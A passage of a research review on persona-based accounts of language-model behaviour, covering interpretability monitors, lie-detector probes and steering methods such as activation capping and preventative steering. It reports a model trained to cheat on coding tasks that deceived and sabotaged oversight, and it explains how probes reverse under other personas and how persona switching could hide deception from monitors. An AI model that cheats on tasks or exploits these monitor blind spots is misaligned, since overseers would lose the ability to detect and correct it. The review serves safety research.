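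The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. These measurements came after fine-tuning, so developers can use them as a warning about a trained model before its release, but not to screen data before training.

The reading rose clearly but the model gave no harmful answers, which fits the trait-space picture slightly better. In the simplest mixture, a rare toxic mode would raise the average reading and the rate of harmful answers in the same proportion. The result suggests that the model instead moved a little in every conversation without crossing the threshold for misbehaviour. The evidence is limited because the test used only 44 questions and a grader whose strict criteria for harm may have let mildly bad answers pass.

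### Readings that depend on the active persona

A fixed threshold works only if a reading always means the same thing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested this with a probe that predicts how much a model likes a task. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B process answers to 500 harmful requests and to harmless versions of them. Under the Assistant persona, the harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on average. When a prompt called for an evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher.

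A monitor that treats a low score as a sign of harmful work would work reasonably well while the Assistant was active. Once the evil persona took over, the monitor would tend to flag harmless work and pass harmful work. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between scores for harmless and harmful work shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse. A threshold set for the Assistant would still become less reliable there.

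A monitor designed for modes could first identify the persona and then apply a threshold suited to it. In a trait space, the threshold could vary continuously with the model's position. Both approaches require examples from more than one character. With a fixed total of 2,000 training tasks, the probe's average correlation with an unfamiliar persona's preferences was 0.49 when the tasks came from one persona and 0.71 when they came from four.

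That improvement came from personas created by prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the Assistant's. A probe may therefore need retraining after fine-tuning, even if it worked on a prompted version of the same character. However, the same kind of probe did transfer to fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

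Measurements of truth can reverse too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. To make it more robust, they included cases where the user had declared an "opposite day" and wanted wrong answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. On questions about chakras, false answers now scored higher for truth than true ones, while scores on general science questions hardly changed.

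This pattern makes the failure hard to notice, because a developer who checked the probe with ordinary science questions during the conversation would conclude that it still worked. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. In a staged argument about AI consciousness, the probe's readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a change in what the model knows.

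Some lie detectors have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one existing probe scored 0.982 out of 1 on Gemma 3 when the model wrote its own answers in character, but only 0.201 when the researchers supplied the character's answers. A second probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4. The paper's own probe scored at least 0.900 in both conditions across three models, so a better design can avoid much of the failure.

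Mahadik and Skapars tried using persona space to make probes more reliable. They recorded average activations for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and a default assistant. They then reduced each new answer to its position on the set's three main components and trained a deception probe on those three numbers. This probe transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on all the activations, but it sometimes did worse on the dataset it was trained on.

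Mahadik and Skapars built a similar probe for sycophancy, where the datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes worked well within each group but poorly across groups, and the persona coordinates improved transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two small Llama models, and they leave open whether such groups reflect distinct personas in the model or result from how they built the coordinates.

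### What both designs could miss

Some output comes from no persona. *The persona selection model* (Marks and colleagues) describes how a chatbot made to repeat one word many times can produce text that resembles its pre-training data. In another case, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model continued what looked like a computer program. A monitor that assigns every answer to the nearest known persona would mislabel such output, and trait readings would reveal little about it. An alarm for activations far from every known persona would help.

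Monitoring is harder if training teaches the network a rule for choosing between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user gets a false impression, but a lie detector would find nothing because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

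A model trained to keep users engaged could likewise learn to try different personas until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the personas has that aim. Each persona could look harmless on every measure. To find the rule for switching between them, a monitor would have to record which persona appears in which situation and look for a pattern, such as the Bob persona appearing only for questions about the Olympics.

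A story's plot could also cause trouble without a bad character. Marks and colleagues suggest that a network might treat a conversation as part of a novel in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. Early readings of the Assistant's traits would be normal because the Assistant has no plan to become corrupt.

Researchers may also mostly find features they already know how to interpret. Features kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training, so studies could overestimate how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. Marks and colleagues call this a streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only where there is light. It could affect the work on the "toxic persona", because Wang and colleagues trained their tool for finding features on GPT-4o's pre-training data.

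### How much behaviour will personas explain?

Marks and colleagues still give three reasons to expect that developers will be able to inspect models from the inside. First, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than unrecognisable drives. Second, the network should represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its pre-training text, so researchers have plenty of examples to study. Third, because the network has to select a persona, that persona's traits may be active while the network runs. The early rise of the toxic persona feature supports the third reason. The reversed readings weaken the second, since characters can share a representation that means something different for each.

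A common objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning will make personas less important. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, starts from a simple reasoning procedure in which a model writes an answer, writes "wait", tries another, repeats this several times and picks the best. The procedure itself contains no character. A persona can affect which answers the model considers and how it chooses among them, but heavy training would also reshape both steps. Pre-training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so the model would have to extrapolate from the Assistant, and the essay argues that it would not extrapolate the way a person would.

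One reply under the essay is that the motives strengthened by earlier training would mostly persist, rather than the model suddenly discovering it is superintelligent and needing a new character. On this view, the main danger is a persona that only appears good and behaves differently once it has enough power. It would still make sense to monitor for such a persona, though it might be hard to detect.

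Marks and colleagues accept part of the objection. Networks with no pre-training have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without any persona, and more post-training gives a language model more opportunity to develop it. But they also argue that reusing a persona is a simple way for a network to fit the training data, and that new pre-training text contains more and more descriptions of AI assistants to build on. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their informal judgement, from experience, is that the persona account did not become a worse guide to behaviour that year. They expect that the account could become much less useful.

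If it does, monitors that start from a list of human traits will miss more, and developers will need ways to find whatever training has changed. Wang and colleagues tried part of such a search by ranking GPT-4o's features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data, without questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100 of 2.1 million features. They still needed a test for the harm to pick out the features that caused it, and they don't know how well the search would work for misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified.

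## Which steering methods suit each picture?

When a monitor finds a model leaving the Assistant's character, developers can steer it back by changing its activations while it runs. The simplest way is to add a fixed multiple of a trait direction at every token. If the model's character is a mixture of personas, steering changes the odds between them, so the multiple has to be large enough to keep a harmful persona improbable. If its character is a position in a space of traits, steering raises or lowers a trait by degrees, so developers can choose how much of it they want.

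### Choosing a dose

Suppose each unit of steering lowers the log-odds of a harmful persona by one. In an ordinary conversation the log-odds start at −7, a probability of about 0.1%, and three units of steering make no visible difference. If a jailbreak raises the log-odds to +4 (98%), three units lower the probability only to 73%, while seven units lower it to 5%. Developers who hold the mixture picture should therefore set the amount of steering using the hardest prompts they expect, because almost any amount looks adequate on ordinary ones.

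In the simplest trait space, a dose of 3 lowers the trait equally in both conversations, so developers can measure the effect of one unit on ordinary prompts and scale it up. Side effects on other traits also grow with the dose, as they do in fine-tuning. In a mixture, side effects stay small until the balance between personas tips, and then the traits change together.

Measured dose curves don't fit neatly into either picture. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adjusted one internal feature of a Gemma model and asked it introspective questions, such as which subject it enjoys thinking about. Without steering, 97% of answers included a disclaimer about being an AI and 6% used "we" for the speaker. At a dose of −200, every answer used "we" and remained coherent, which the paper counts as a switch of mode, but 61% still included a disclaimer. This suggests that the old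 speaker had not fully disappeared, unless the new one also describes itself as an AI.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering produced nonsense. Near the threshold, the answers formed two peaks, with most either on topic or completely derailed and few in between. This resembles the prediction for separate modes, except that one of the two outcomes is a breakdown rather than another character.

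Steering along a single direction can also produce several characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and then asked for its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it answered as "C-17", who prays to the god of the code.

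For finer control, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find directions that tracked the scores. To test the extraversion direction, they asked the model to choose the five statements out of ten that suited it best. As they increased the steering strength, its choices went from introverted to extraverted in steps of unequal size. A trait that varies continuously could produce the same steps, because the model can only choose whole statements.

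The effect disappeared when the prompt also described an extraverted character. A mixture easily explains this if the steering can't outweigh the evidence from the description, but a trait scale with a ceiling explains it too. Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, which may not be enough to affect a long answer.

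### Activation capping

A fixed dose pushes the model even when it is behaving normally. Activation capping acts only when the model's position on the Assistant Axis falls below a floor. The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* set it up for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in three steps:

1. They measured the positions of 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability.
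2. They tried blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths, because capping had to act on several layers at once to be useful. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.
3. At every token, they corrected the activations in each of those layers by the formula

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h · v* − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and *τ* (tau) is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the model's position *h · v* is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of *v* and brings the model up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes, whereas adding a fixed 3 units would have moved the model to 10. The paper reports that the 25th percentile is also roughly the Assistant's own average, so the floor probably corrects many ordinary answers as well as extreme ones.

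The researchers tested capping against persona-based jailbreaks, using 1,100 pairs of a jailbreak and a harmful question. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. A rate of 80% would therefore fall to about 32%, so capping is only a partial defence.

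Capabilities barely declined on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The researchers appear to have chosen the best setting using the same tests that they report, so the balance between steering and capability could be a little worse on new tests.

To test capping against drift, they replayed the worrying conversations described earlier with capping switched on. Qwen still played the insider-trading broker, but it refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Llama had originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the signs of serious distress. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a conversation would develop if the user could react to the capped model. There are also too few cases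 to estimate how often capping prevents harm.

A small test on Llama-3.1-8B gives some evidence about longer conversations. The researchers who built the Big Five add-on weights described earlier tried to keep the model's openness low for 15 turns. A system prompt worked at first, but its effect faded. Capping and the add-on weights each kept openness low throughout.

### Why a cap works with or without basins

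A cap suits a basin especially well. In the earlier example, the basin's edge lies 6 units from the Assistant, so a cap at 5 units lets the model move freely inside the basin but prevents it from crossing into another one. When the pressure ends, the basin brings the model back. Tightening the cap to 3 units would help only against harm that occurs inside the basin.

A smooth space has no sharp boundary for a cap to protect, but a cap still stops small pushes from adding up. Each tightening of the cap prevents slightly more harm but also removes slightly more flexibility, so developers have to decide where to stop. A cap also works in a plain mixture if the position on the axis tracks the log-odds. For example, keeping the combined log-odds of all harmful personas at −3 or below would limit their total probability to about 5%.

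The success of capping therefore doesn't favour any of these accounts, but testing more closely spaced floors might. If there is an edge, harm should fall sharply once the floor passes it and then level off. Four percentiles are too few to show such a pattern.

A cap on one axis also misses changes in other directions. For example, a cap that allowed the angel role would also allow the demon role, which is equally far along the axis. Developers could cap other directions, such as malice, if they knew which ones mattered.

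### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Capping has to continue for as long as the model is in use, but preventative steering is applied only during fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this method in their 2025 work on persona vectors. Developers add the unwanted trait's direction to the activations while the model trains on data that would teach it the trait, then remove it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the direction already added, the model doesn't need to shift along it to fit the data.

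Both pictures explain this the same way they explain inoculation prompting, with the vector in place of the instruction. But the vector can be too strong. If the training answers have a sycophancy level of 10 and the vector supplies 12, training pushes the model 2 units the other way, and the finished model is less sycophantic than at the start.

The main argument for preventative steering is that it preserves a model's abilities. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, attribute this recommendation to Chen and Arditi, who compared the method with steering after training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 recent facts raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%, but it also invented facts more often. Steering after training strongly enough to undo this increase cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering undid it with accuracy at 79% and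 did not lower scores on a general knowledge test. When Chen and Arditi used preventative steering with harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination dropped from their normal levels to about zero, as the 12-unit example would predict.

Tang and colleagues checked whether the method also preserves safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination, applying the hallucination vector at increasing strengths, and then gave the models harmful requests from a standard test. After training without the vector, the models retained at least 89% of the trait, as measured on the team's scale.

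| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, highest dose | Hallucination score, highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data itself weakened refusals, and the vector prevented some of that damage. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which could be why so much hallucination remained.

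The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent side effects. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on a second safety test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run. A general knowledge score would not have shown any of these shifts.

Tang and colleagues could not compare the two methods at equal strength, because they applied steering after training only to the original models. This steering reduced both traits to below 6%, mostly without harming coherence, but in Llama the strongest steering against hallucination cut coherence to 40%.

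Preventative steering may avoid one weakness of inoculation prompting, in which the wording of the added instruction can later trigger the unwanted behaviour. When researchers compared the two methods by putting the instruction back after training, models trained with preventative steering misbehaved less in most tests than those trained with the instruction, presumably because no text had become a cue. The best steering coefficient varies. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used preventative steering as a baseline in nine training setups and got better results with a coefficient of 5 than with 1, whereas Chen and Arditi needed only 1.25 when they steered every layer.

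### Moving several traits at once

If traits are separate scales, developers should be able to set each one independently. The Big Five add-on weights come fairly close to allowing this. The researchers trained ten sets for Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each trait, and every set moved its own trait more than any other. When they combined the set that lowers conscientiousness with the set that raises extraversion, each trait ended up near the level its own set produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

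Raising agreeableness made Llama resist more jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well kept most of that protection and caused far fewer needless refusals. We would expect a trait space to allow this kind of adjustment. But the training method evidently has side effects of its own. A control set, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, had almost as much effect as the agreeableness set on how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made.

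*PERSONA* (2026) found that steering a model's activations towards nervousness also made it more careless, and this side effect was 18% as large as the main effect. A side effect of that size is manageable for one trait, but such effects could add up when steering dozens.

The widest test so far, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), gave a less orderly result. It steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, such as humour, anger and optimism. The model expressed both traits strongly in 64 of the 171 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both faded in 40. We would expect the first outcome if traits varied on independent scales, and the second if personas competed.

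All 40 failures involved two traits that the model did not normally show. Pairs that included one of its default traits, such as conscientiousness in many assistants, never lost both. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a map is a better metaphor for persona vectors than a set of sliders. However, they applied both vectors at full strength. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 add up to a vector 1.7 times as long as either, so some failures may have occurred because the combined steering was too strong.

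Interference can also build up between layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive each trait vector from unsteered activations. Once a vector in an early layer has changed the activations, a vector in a later layer may no longer point towards its trait. Developers who want to steer several traits would have to derive the later vectors while the earlier ones are active.

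### Broken text and unresponsive models

Every steering method that adds a fixed dose makes the text incoherent if the dose is large enough, but the limit varies widely by model and trait. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B stayed mostly coherent at doses between −2.5 and 2.5, while at −6 between 25% and 57% of its answers were degenerate. Mistral 7B had a narrower safe range, and Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini tolerated every dose tested. In Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, Llama 3.1 8B responded smoothly to doses of up to 3 in either direction for psychopathy, but only up to 1.5 for moral nihilism.

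Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models and found that all nine related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models and barely rose with steering. These traits had little room to rise, so the result doesn't show whether developers could lower them.

In other cases, steering fails because the vector is unsuitable. Zeng and colleagues needed evil answers to extract a vector for evil, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write them. They instead extracted the vector from a version that others had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 62 out of 100. So a model that seems impossible to steer may only lack a suitable vector. Bigelow and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for phi-4-mini.

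The standard deviation of those scores was 44 points, and the largest possible for scores from 0 to 100 with that average is 49, so most answers must have been close to one end of the scale or the other. A mixture of two personas would produce this pattern, but so would a single character that sometimes refuses. Zeng and colleagues found refusals, which began in the model's written reasoning when it detected that it was heading towards harmful content.

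Few tests have been done on larger models so far. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum essay, reports that the range of usable doses shrank as models grew. Its author suspects that steering against a fact the model clearly knows does more damage than steering against a vague impression, so the result may not apply to character. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. With a uniform push, the activations moved further from their target as the dose rose, and the text became less coherent. Two other methods aim for a target and, like capping, adjust the push to the model's current position. They disturbed the activations much less.

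All these methods require access to a model's activations or weights, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss et al., 2026) used only prompts, on models that included DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Three copies of a model played games in which each could cooperate with the others or betray them. After games with a malicious player, the share of statements in a psychopathy questionnaire that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with rose by 35 percentage points. The increase was 46 points when the researchers repeated the model's system prompt at every turn, but only 1 point when they also reminded it of statements it had agreed with before the games, such as one about treating people kindly.

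The repeated system prompt described the model as a competitive player, so it may have strengthened the character that the game was bringing out. On the mixture picture, the kind statements used as reminders were evidence for a different character. On the trait-space picture, they pushed the model back towards its earlier position. But these statements came from the same collection of questionnaires that measured the outcome, so Llama may partly have been staying consistent with the wording in its context.
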